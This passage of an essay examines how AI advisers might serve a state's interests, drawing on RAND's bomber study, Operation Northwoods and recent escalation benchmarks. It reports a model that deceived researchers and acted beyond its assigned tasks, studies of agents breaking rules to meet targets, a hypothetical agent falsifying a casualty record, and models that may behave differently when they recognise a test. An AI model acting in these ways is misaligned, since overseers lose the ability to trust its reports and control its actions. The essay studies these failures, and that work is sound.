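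The objective gave the crews' lives no weight. Banzhaf told Marketplace (2019) that the Air Force asked RAND whether it had thought about the crews, and RAND replied that it hadn't known how to put a number on their lives. Many of the senior officers were former pilots, and they were furious. They had probably never thought they would need to tell anyone that crews mattered.

One of RAND's alternative models minimised lives lost for each unit of damage, but the main recommendation came from the model that ignored deaths. The study had other faults. It assumed that bombers could fly only from North America and would have time for only one strike, and both assumptions favoured propeller planes over the newer jets that the Air Force wanted. So the generals had several reasons to dislike the plan. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, from the Washington defence think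 tank CSBA, concludes that the Air Force "rightly rejected" the advice.

RAND's economists then argued for years about how to choose what a study should maximise, which they called the criterion problem. Jack Hirshleifer thought that lives could have a price. If the Air Force would rather lose $15,000 of equipment than a man whose replacement costs $10,000 to train, it values his life at more than the cost of training his replacement. The model would value him at the most equipment the Air Force would give up to save him. Charles Hitch and Roland McKean didn't think any such figure would be generally valid. They preferred to show commanders the trade-off between lives and dollars and let them choose.

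Jack Carlson, a former Air Force fighter pilot, tried Hirshleifer's approach in a 1963 dissertation by inferring the value of a pilot's life from past decisions. The Air Force's instructions on when to eject after a certain control failure implied a value of at least $270,000. Its spending on an escape capsule for the B-58 bomber implied at least $1.17 million, and perhaps $9 million. These are minimums, so they don't contradict each other, but they give an optimizer very little help in choosing one weight.

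Hitch (1955) described the wider difficulty in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, a paper for Air Force audiences. In the Second World War, an analyst choosing a bomber formation could minimise losses for a given amount of damage. Deciding what kind of air force to build over ten years is much harder, because the best force for a nuclear war isn't the best one for small wars. The underlying problem, Hitch argued, was that no clear and usable statement of national objectives existed.

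Hitch still saw a use for analysis, since generals and members of Congress face the same conflicts between objectives. He wrote that a clever analysis can hide those conflicts just as a clever speech can. Where decision-makers wanted different things, he thought the analyst should tell them which system to choose for each aim. By 1960, in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, he was arguing that analysts should help clarify the objectives rather than hope for an authority to supply them.

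The missing limit was noticed only because RAND's plan went to people who cared about the crews. They might not have listed "don't treat pilots as expendable" in advance, but they recognised the omission as soon as they saw its result. If an AI agent had already started ordering the propeller planes, they would have had much less time to notice.

### When the Joint Chiefs proposed staging attacks

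A rule against staging an attack on your own tanker may need to be stated, even though it sounds obvious. In March 1962, the most senior US military officers proposed staging something very similar.

Edward Lansdale, who ran the US government's secret campaign against Fidel Castro, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for pretexts that would justify invading Cuba, according to the National Security Archive (2001). The Joint Chiefs replied with *Justification for US Military Intervention in Cuba* (1962), which went to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara as part of a project code-named Northwoods. They suggested blowing up an American ship in Guantánamo Bay and blaming Cuba. They also suggested setting off bombs in Miami and sinking a boatload of Cuban refugees, "real or simulated".

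Their most elaborate idea was to fake the shooting down of a chartered airliner. Passengers travelling under false names would board a painted duplicate of a civilian plane, and the planners would convert the original into a drone. The two planes would meet south of Florida. The duplicate would secretly land its passengers at an air base in Florida, while the drone continued along the planned route. Over Cuba, the drone would send a distress call reporting an attack by Cuban fighters, and a radio signal would blow it up. The planners liked this idea because international radio stations would report the attack, so the United States wouldn't have to "sell" the story.

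They did consider some limits. They wanted to act within a few months, before the Soviet Union could commit itself to defending Cuba, and they worried about the security risk of obtaining an aircraft that looked like a Soviet MiG. They treated world opinion as something to influence. But they never listed deceiving allies or the American public as a drawback. They concluded, correctly, that their suggestions "satisfactorily respond to the statement of the problem".

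The Joint Chiefs of Staff also advised against sending the paper to American officers assigned to NATO or to the head of the American delegation on the United Nations' military committee. They gave no reason, and this may have been ordinary secrecy. But these officers worked alongside the people whom the plan would deceive. The Chiefs may have known that allies would object, and responded by keeping the plan secret instead of dropping it.

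President Kennedy rejected the proposals, and no released document shows that anyone carried them out, according to The Black Vault's *Operation Northwoods*, a collection of declassified records. At a White House meeting that month, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, mentioned plans to create pretexts. Kennedy answered bluntly that they were not discussing the use of American forces, and added that the four divisions Lemnitzer had in mind might be busy in Berlin or elsewhere. An AI that learned from this exchange might conclude that the problem with the plan was a shortage of troops.

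In fairness, the Joint Chiefs were asked for pretexts, and the list of ideas they sent was preliminary. But they had spent their lives in the society whose rules they were proposing to break, which should worry anyone who expects an AI to infer the limits from a narrowly worded task.

### What a deniable act can cost

Suppose an AI finds a cheap way to weaken the rival's batteries in the strait. A freighter carrying missile parts will stop at a friendly country's port, where agents could sabotage its engine without hurting anyone. Nobody could prove who did it, so the plan scores very well on the thirty-day count of safe passages.

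In 1985, the environmental group Greenpeace planned to use a ship, the *Rainbow Warrior*, in protests against French nuclear tests. That July, French agents sank it in the harbour of Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, and a photographer drowned. New Zealand police arrested two of the agents within days, and the French government admitted responsibility after two months of denials. It later apologised and paid New Zealand $7 million. France could easily afford the money, but it had attacked a ship in a friendly country and lied about it.

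An exposed lie can also make later denials less believable. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, the US government said the plane had been doing weather research. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot, and a summit in Paris collapsed soon afterwards.

Even an act done openly can harm a country's interests if it sets a precedent. Western governments that recognised Kosovo's independence from Serbia in 2008 insisted that it was a special case, but Russia cited Kosovo when it annexed Crimea in 2014.

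An AI could try to include such costs by scoring a covert act as

B − p × C

where B is the benefit, p is the chance of exposure and C is the cost if it happens. If the benefit is 10 points and the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, the act is worth doing as long as exposure would cost less than 200 points.

This treats each act separately. After twenty such acts, the chance that at least one has been exposed is about 64 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. An ally that discovers one act will probably look for others, so C grows with each secret act the state has already committed. Estimates of p are also unreliable. A system that searches thousands of covert plans will tend to pick those whose risk of exposure it has underestimated, just as the planning staff picked plans that had scored well by luck.

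### Does backing down damage credibility?

Scholars disagree about how much reputation matters, which makes C harder to estimate. They have argued mostly about reputation for resolve, meaning whether others expect a state to stand firm because it did so before.

Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), argued that such reputations rarely form in the way leaders fear. He drew on psychology to propose that people attribute behaviour they dislike to someone's character and behaviour they like to circumstances. If the government backs down in the strait, the rival is pleased and assumes that circumstances forced it to. An ally is disappointed and may decide that the government is weak. But if the government stands firm, the ally attributes that to circumstances, so fighting doesn't build the intended reputation. Mercer based this on crises among the European powers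 before the First World War.

Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) by studying how leaders judged their opponents in crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War. He found that leaders looked at the other side's current power and interests, not at whether it had backed down before. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over West Berlin and let them pass, yet Western leaders didn't start treating his threats as empty.

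Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo responded in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that this research studied the wrong cases. A rival that expects a state to stand firm may never start a crisis, so studies of crises miss the cases where reputation worked best. They analyzed a large number of disputes statistically and found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. This is probably the better test of whether reputation deters challengers, but states that back down may also be weaker in ways the data don't capture. Leaders in a crisis may still think mainly about power and interests, as Press found.

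The disagreement could change what an AI recommends. Suppose the rival offers to stop harassing ships that pay a toll. Paying would lose the country 20 points, and months of escorts would lose it 50. If reputation has no value, the AI should recommend paying. If giving in would invite challenges that lose the country more than another 30 points, it should recommend the escorts. An AI can't find the right figure just by reading the research, because the researchers disagree. It could follow Hitch's advice and tell ministers that its recommendation changes at 30 points, so that they can argue about whether the further loss would be higher or lower.

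A staged attack or an act of sabotage in a friendly port damages a state's reputation for honesty, not its reputation for resolve. Anne Sartori argued in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that when other states have caught a state bluffing, they are less likely to believe what it says later. You can accept everything Press wrote about standing firm and still think that lying to allies harms a state. A single "reputation" term in the score would combine honesty with resolve, and could make the AI more willing to fight over minor insults when the government only wanted it to avoid deceiving its friends.

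### Have language models already learned these limits?

When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018, research on teaching machines human norms seemed to have barely begun. Developers have since trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including histories of the *Rainbow Warrior* and angry books about Northwoods. If you asked a current model whether to stage an attack on your own tanker, it would almost certainly name most of the objections. This weakens any argument that assumes a machine knows only what is written in its objective.

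But states don't always behave the way people write about them. In 2013, after reports that American intelligence had monitored her phone, German Chancellor Angela Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable. It later emerged that Germany's own foreign intelligence service had spied on friendly governments too. A model that learned the limit from public statements would rule out spying that many governments treat as routine, while one that learned it from governments' conduct might conclude that any spying is acceptable if it goes undetected.

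Some limits also depend on facts that no published text contains. For example, a foreign minister may have privately promised an ally last week that no warship would enter its waters. A model can take promises into account in general and still miss this one, unless it checks the right files or checks with officials.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested whether agents notice unstated constraints. In each of their 205 scenarios, a user makes a simple request, but the right solution depends on something the user doesn't mention, which might concern privacy, a disability or the risk of a catastrophe. The agent can discover the constraint by exploring its surroundings, which another language model simulates. In the strait, an equivalent would be a request for the fastest convoy route when the harbour schedule shows a hospital ship using the same channel.

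The best of the 16 models passed 48.3 per cent of the 205 scenarios. The scenarios deliberately hide complications behind simple requests, so the models would presumably do better on everyday work. They also date from February 2026, and newer models may score higher. Even so, a model that could explain why privacy matters might still fail to look for a privacy problem that nobody had mentioned, and a minister would not tolerate that for long from an officer.

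### Knowing a limit and keeping it

An agent may also recognise a limit and break it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents act when a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. Each scenario takes several steps and measures the agent's performance with a number. In one version the agent is told to deliver a particular result, while in the other it is only under pressure to score well, so any decision to break a rule is more clearly its own.

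A convoy agent might have to report that 95 per cent of ships arrived unharmed. If a commander ordered it to reach 95 per cent and it recorded a missile hit as an engine fire to comply, it would resemble the Vietnam platoons whose officers sent them back to recount the bodies. But if it falsified the record merely because the navy was tracking its results, better orders wouldn't fix the problem.

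Li, Fung and colleagues found many cases in which models, when asked later, judged their own actions unethical, so ignorance of the rule can't fully explain the violations. But asking about ethics directs a model's attention to ethics, which the original task may not have done. The models may not have considered the rule while they worked. That would be easier to fix than if they had considered it and decided the target mattered more, but an evaluator who sees only the final actions can't easily tell which happened.

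One remedy from economics is to reward the measurable result less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that strong rewards for one task can draw effort away from another that nobody can measure. Schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than by test scores, because the scores don't capture creative problem-solving. A navy could likewise train its convoy agent with a weaker reward for safe arrivals. The navy would probably get slightly worse convoys, but the agent would gain less by falsifying a report.

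Researchers continue to build such tests. *Unfinished-Bench* (November 2026) measures rule violations by agents that work for long periods in realistic workplaces. It resembles the work of an agent that reroutes escorts every night more closely than a single-question test does.

Developers have found the same problem in their own models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. The model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected it to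 be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

It's encouraging that OpenAI caught this before release and gave up a launch over it. The Pentagon relies heavily on such decisions, since it wants new models in use within thirty days of their public release. In this case, a developer can write down the limit, which is to stay within the assigned task, and check a log of the agent's actions against it. But OpenAI's testers can't check whether a model would keep a foreign minister's private promise to an ally, because they don't know the promise exists.

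## What do current models do when told to serve a state?

Researchers can test how a model treats a state's interests by putting it in charge of an invented country, or having it advise a real one, and recording what it chooses. Several groups have done this since 2024, mostly to look for escalation. They differed in how much they told the model about what its country wanted. Some told it nothing, so their results show how a model acts when nobody has specified its goal.

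### Eight countries for fourteen days

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reused the design and described how it worked. One language model played all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 days. Each country had its own history and objectives, and each day the model picked that country's actions from a list of 27. A language model then summarised what had changed in the world, and every country received the summary the next day. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and three starting points: a neutral world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

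All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Escalation jumped suddenly and unpredictably. It was worst with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained on human ratings. The countries this model played had the same objectives as those played by the other models, so the difference probably came from training rather than the instructions.

Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament up to 60 for nuclear escalation. One nuclear action therefore cancelled out thirty peaceful ones, and a few rare events could dominate an average. The score also did not reflect whether a country had good reason to act, so a country that mobilised against an invader would score as more escalatory than one that surrendered.

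In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and had models simulate the same teams. The people and the models agreed a good deal overall, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to specify a government's outlook in a prompt, though developers have since replaced those models several times.

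### Adding fewer than fifty words

Elbaum and Panter thought the alarm over such results was premature. They ran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They kept the countries' objectives the same and changed two things that any user can change.

A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks its words. Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. The countries' goals stayed the same, so much of the escalation apparently came from randomness. The scoring probably exaggerated the effect of randomness, because on a scale from −2 to 60 a random action is much more likely to raise the average than to lower it.

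The other change was a short addition to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

| Addition to the prompt | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| A summary of research on how conflicts escalate | about 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to think about balancing objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

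The last two additions made the model write down its private thoughts on the subject before it acted. This helped much more than giving it facts about escalation, perhaps because the model already had most of those facts and wasn't using them. Nuclear actions also fell to zero with the de-escalation instruction, but there had been only about six across all ten default runs, so that drop is based on few events.

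Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they could not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. A country that handed over a province to avoid a fight would have scored very well. Telling the model to think about de-escalation made it de-escalate, but also gave it a new goal. In the strait, that instruction might push an AI towards negotiation even if escorts would serve the country better.

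### Weights that nobody chose

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) reports a simpler experiment that shows more clearly what a model does without a stated goal. Chupilkin told GPT-4o-mini that it was the leader of Country A, a nuclear-armed major power, and described one of five crises, some of which closely resembled Iraq in 2003 or Ukraine in 2022. He then asked it to answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether it would order an invasion within a month. The prompt did not specify what Country A wanted.

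Each prompt also listed seven facts, each with two possible values, which makes 128 combinations for each crisis. Chupilkin ran every combination 100 times, which gave him 64,000 answers and let him estimate each fact's separate effect.

| Fact | Change from low to high | Effect on the invasion score |
|---|---|---|
| Public support at home | 25% to 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of a quick victory | 30% or less to 70% or more | +22.9 |
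| International condemnation | limited to universal | −8.9 |
| Country A's military deaths | 1,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic damage | 2% of GDP or less to 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | 5,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| Window of opportunity | stable to closing soon | +1.1 |

Nobody gave the model the weights that the staff in the strait would have had to set for themselves, so it used its own. It gave a swing in public opinion at home more than four times as much weight as the listed increase in civilian deaths. The comparison depends partly on the ranges Chupilkin chose, since military deaths rise at least tenfold in the table while civilian deaths may only double. But a minister who read only the final recommendation would not know that the model had given public opinion so much weight.

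Other models gave very different answers. For the crisis resembling Ukraine, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged 32.7, while its GPT-4o averaged 2.1. Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 39.1. Unlike the others, it became less willing to invade when victory was likely, which made Chupilkin suspect that it had struggled with the scenario.

The question is slightly misspecified. As printed, it always asks about invading Country B, but in one of the five crises Country B is a partner asking for help against an invasion. That crisis received the highest average score, 43.4. The model presumably took the question to be about defending Country B, which was probably the right reading, but the score alone can't confirm this.

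### The same payoff as a gain or a loss

People tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, a pattern that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979 as part of prospect theory. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether language models do this too. Payne, who works at King's College London, gave five models three options in several international disputes:

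- Negotiate, for a certain half-point.
- Match the rival's move, for a 50 per cent chance of one point.
- Escalate, for a 25 per cent chance of two points.

All three are worth half a point on average. Some prompts presented the points as gains and others as losses that the country could prevent. Each model answered each version 25 times.

In a maritime crisis much like the one in the strait, the models matched the rival's move in 45 per cent of answers when the points were gains and in 75 per cent when they were losses. With losses instead of gains, the share rose from 32.5 to 75 per cent in a border dispute but fell from 18 to 12 per cent in a trade dispute. When Payne gave two of the models only the mathematics, without the stories, they were indifferent between the options every time.

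The explanations from OpenAI's o3 suggest how the wording had this effect. In one run where the wording described a loss, the model listed the objective "restore sovereignty over the entire zone" and rejected the half-point because it would permanently concede half the area. In another run, it described the half-point as a guaranteed territorial gain and aimed to preserve its alliances and economic stability. It calculated the same averages in both runs. The wording seems to have changed the goal the model wrote for itself, not just its willingness to take risks.

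The models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 answers to the English prompts. Payne concluded that earlier warnings about escalation were too simple. But his design gave the models no reason to escalate, because negotiating was worth just as much and carried no risk. A model that was very cautious in this test could still recommend a strike that offered a real advantage.

Even this caution varied with the language. In a French version of the border dispute, the models escalated in 12 of 245 answers. That is still rare, but the advice shouldn't depend on the language of the briefing, because translation doesn't change a country's interests.

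### When the other side can answer

Payne's next experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear-armed superpowers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. One side had better technology and the other stronger conventional forces. The crises included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

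On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Its options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, and it saw only their descriptions, without numbers showing how severe each one was. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing an action with a more dangerous one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

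The models bluffed and reasoned at length about each other's beliefs. One wrote that the other side "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". A government would want some of this from an adviser on deterrence. But no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing badly, and at most they reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models showed little sign of treating nuclear weapons as taboo, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare.

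A state sometimes needs to make concessions. In 1962, President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. An adviser that never recommended concessions would have left out that part of the solution.

The results also changed when the scenario included a deadline. Against the other models, Claude won all six open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as apparently passive in open-ended crises but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. The samples are small, and only certain crises had deadlines, so other features of those crises may explain part of the difference. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only on open-ended crises would have given a very misleading idea of how it would behave with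 a deadline.

This study and the one in which models almost never escalated differed too much for a comparison to show which is right. The later study used newer models, gave them opponents who could retaliate, ran for many turns instead of one, and ended with a winner. A model trying to win may reasonably take risks that a model choosing between equal payoffs would not.

### Greenland

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulates a real dispute, President Trump's campaign to acquire Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Each game lasted five rounds, with eight possible actions. Adl and Williams counted four as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threats to leave the alliance.

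In the English games, escalation made up 10.7 per cent of actions with a neutral prompt, 10.9 per cent with a prompt about international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, and 28.6 per cent with a prompt that presented American coercion as a real possibility. On a broader index that also covered deception and broken norms, the coercion prompt raised every model's score, by 0.015 for Claude and 0.183 for Kimi.

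Adl and Williams conclude that legal language can largely cancel the effect of coercive language, but their figures don't quite show this, because the legal and coercive prompts were separate versions of the scenario. Comparing 10.9 with 10.7 per cent shows only that the models' results were about the same with a legal reminder as with a neutral prompt. A further version, which mixed legal and coercive language, would be a better test of whether legal language restrains a model that has also been given coercive language.

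The rise to 28.6 per cent covers all six roles, so it includes Danish forces preparing to defend Greenland as well as American threats to take it. A stand-in program also generated the answers for part of the archive without calling any model. The main English sample contains 77,137 actions, which matches the full set of 2,572 English games, including 317 that the authors classed as fake and 70 that they weren't sure about. If those games were spread evenly across the versions, they could explain most of the rise, but not all of it.

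The same problem undermines the study's most appealing result, that the United States sometimes acquired Greenland peacefully. This happened in 58 games, but 49 of them were in Danish or Chinese, and the study's check classed no games in those languages as real.

### The same crisis with another country's name

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which is also the most careful about repetition. The researchers come from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, the main contractor for the Pentagon's Thunderforge planning software. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

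The prompt described each model as "an advisor on nuclear decision-making" and required it to recommend one of the listed options. It didn't state the country's goals. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of America's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The United States can avoid escalating, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a nuclear threat, reasoning that it would set a clear limit without starting a nuclear war.

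Across the 76 escalation scenarios, Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23 per cent. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The country's name made a bigger difference. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. An earlier benchmark by Jensen and a partly different team found nearly the opposite, with models acting most aggressively as the United States or Britain. The earlier benchmark used other models and covered intervention and alliances as well as escalation, so both results can be right. You can't predict from one benchmark which country's name will make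 a model more aggressive in another.

Jensen and colleagues avoid calling these differences bias, because countries do have different nuclear policies. In a small sample that they reviewed by hand, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models apparently inferred the missing objective from the country's name. That is sensible when the government still follows the policies the model learned in training. But the White House's strategies of 2000 and 2025 differed on whether spreading democracy was a national interest, so a model that inferred American goals from the name alone could easily pursue those of a previous administration.

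Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and about officials who favoured a strategic nuclear strike had less effect. It raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

Repeating a question often changed the answer. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek that figure was 42 per cent. The researchers shuffled the options each time. The order of options can affect a model's choice, but they found only small preferences for particular positions in these scenarios.

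A more consistent model isn't necessarily safer. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation, but it chose to use nuclear weapons, and also chose not to escalate at all, more often than any other model. One kind of question is also not enough to judge how a model treats nuclear weapons. Gemini and GLM refused to join arms control agreements in about 70 per cent of answers, but all eight models advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them at least 99 per cent of the time.

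### What the wording of a goal can do

The nuclear benchmark measures all these influences on one scale, so they can be compared fairly. Changing the country moved the average nuclear share by up to 21 percentage points, changing the model moved it by about 15, and adding the alarming sentences moved it by at most 8. Choosing the model may therefore deserve more of a ministry's time than wording the prompt.

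These experiments provide much less evidence about how the wording of the goal affects a model's recommendations. Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Chupilkin gave the models a national goal, and Elbaum and Panter kept the countries' goals fixed. A more direct test would run the strait crisis with "protect the national interest", then with a ranked list of interests, and then with the same list in another order. If the recommendations stayed the same, the specification would have had no effect on them. If they changed, someone could check whether they changed as the ministers intended.

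Such a test would also show whether a short instruction corrects a model or merely pushes it in one direction. Asking a model to think about de-escalation moved it toward de-escalation, but nobody has shown that it then made better decisions for its country. Adl and Williams cite 2025 research in which telling models to be unbiased could instead increase their geopolitical bias.

### How much of this would hold in a real headquarters?

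A simulation has no real consequences, and a model may treat it as fiction. It may also recognise that it is being tested. In Payne's study of risk, o3 once mentioned prospect theory while answering a question in symbols that hadn't named the theory. That is only one remark, but models can recognise a test without mentioning it. A model that recognises a test might be more cautious than it would be in a real crisis, to look safe, or bolder, because it is only a game. The escalation rates in these studies are therefore poor predictors of how often a model would recommend a strike to an actual minister.

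The lists of options distort the results too. In the nuclear benchmark, two of the five escalation options were nuclear, so an adviser choosing at random would have picked one of them 40 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues repeated some prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control, and in all 14 of those arms control answers they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Much of the apparent hostility to arms control may reflect the lack of the answer a diplomat would want. The models in Payne's crisis games never backed down even though surrender was on their list, so a missing option can't explain that result.

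Most of the models tested are out of date. Some of the experiments used models that were small or cheap even at the time, and developers have released more capable ones since the newest study. But the older models differed among themselves, and so did the newer ones. In the English Greenland games, with the caveat about fake data, the share of escalation ranged from 8.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.7 per cent for Kimi. The next generation of models is unlikely to give uniform advice, and nobody can say in advance which model will be the most aggressive, so a government would need to test each new one before relying on it.

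The hardest problem is that there is no right answer to judge the models against. Jensen and colleagues didn't compare them with human experts, partly because experts disagree so sharply that a useful comparison would need a great many of them. Without such a standard, we can't say that 31 per cent is too high for North Korea or that 10 per cent is about right for the United States, or conclude that models in general are more warlike than governments. Of the studies here, only Lamparth's compares models directly with experts, and it used models from 2024.

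We can identify the inconsistency without deciding which answer is right. If a model given the same facts recommends a nuclear threat one day and a conventional one the next, its choice depends partly on chance. This may be harmless if the two options are almost equally good, but a minister who asks only once would never learn that the model could have recommended the other. We also don't need a right answer to identify the effect of describing the same payoff as a gain or a loss, because Payne made the payoffs identical. Neither result proves that a current model would do the same, but both are easy to check. A ministry could ask its own system the same question twenty times, reword it, and see what changes.

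### How few people have looked

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), Pozniak and Sania of Harvard's Belfer Center survey public research of this kind. They used keywords to narrow down 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026, then judged the most promising titles and abstracts with help from language models. They found only 12 relevant papers. Five dealt directly with real foreign policy or military decisions, including the studies by Rivera and Lamparth. The other seven used games such as *Diplomacy*, a board game about alliances and betrayal set before the First World War.

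Five is an undercount, because it leaves out the 2025 studies by Elbaum and Panter, Chupilkin and Payne, and Payne's crisis games of February 2026, all of which appeared before the cut-off. Some may have been missing from the collections that Pozniak and Sania searched, and a search of titles and abstracts will miss papers that use different terms for their subject. But even if the true number were five times as high, it would be less than 0.1 per cent of the records.

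Pozniak and Sania think foreign policy is hard to test for reasons that more studies won't remove. Governments hide their preferences from each other and sometimes lie about them, and nobody sees how a rejected policy would have turned out. An agreement can collapse long after a simulation has ended. Governments also pursue several aims, such as security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at home. Whoever writes a test must decide how much each aim counts, so Pozniak and Sania argue that defining success is "partly a political act".

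A researcher who gives disarmament an escalation score of −2 and nuclear escalation a score of 60, for example, has judged what a state should do, even if most of us would agree. If developers trained models to do well on that test, they would be teaching the models that judgement as part of the national interest. A model trained this way might never recommend escorts, because sending warships into a strait would always worsen its score.

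Pozniak and Sania would rather reward a system for showing the trade-offs and admitting uncertainty than for finding the one correct policy. They also propose testing it on smaller tasks, with people combining the results. Grading smaller tasks is more practical than grading an entire foreign policy, and reviewers can check whether a system listed the legal objections to a strike without agreeing on whether to launch it. But a system could list every trade-off and still recommend the wrong option.

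Governments and their suppliers may have better tests that they keep secret, as Pozniak and Sania acknowledge. If those tests score recommendations by quality, someone has already written down what counts as good for the country, and the public can't see that definition or who wrote it.

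## Is the problem solved if the AI only advises?

In most of those simulations, a language model chose what a country did. A real government can keep that choice and ask the AI only for advice. Officials would then supply the values missing from the objective and reject any plan that breaks an unwritten limit.

This is a good argument, because people can often recognise a bad plan without having listed in advance what would make it bad. The Air Force's generals did so with RAND's bomber plan, and a minister who reads a proposal to sabotage a freighter in a friendly port can do the same.

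### Machines predict, people judge

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) gives the fullest version of the argument. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether the rival is about to mine the strait. Judgement means deciding what each outcome is worth. AI makes prediction easier, which increases demand for the judgement that goes with it, just as a fall in the price of bread increases demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make human judgement more important in war.

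In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they sorted military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgement is.

| | Plenty of data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People work with machines (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

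Rerouting escorts every night has fairly clear aims and plenty of data, while a decision to bomb the coast has neither. The argument is also compatible with some automation, since people can make a judgement once and have a machine apply it repeatedly, if they can define the conditions precisely.

In 2020, Goldfarb and Lindsay could say that nearly every impressive AI achievement, such as recognising images or winning at Go, was a success in prediction. Language models predict too, but the text they predict includes other people's judgements. If you ask one whether to strike, it will write a recommendation that already gives some considerations more weight than others, as when one model gave public opinion more weight than civilian deaths.

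Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that writing a judgement isn't the same as having the authority to make it. They would be right, however much the models improve. But they also forecast how organisations will behave, and that forecast looks weaker. If a machine can produce a passable judgement as easily as a prediction, a busy ministry may want less human judgement.

### How models do as staff officers

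*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, in which a military staff reads all its available information and defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the models' briefs. In one crisis, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians while also preparing for regime change in case it is ordered. A good brief has to keep the two missions separate so that the protection doesn't look like a pretext for invasion.

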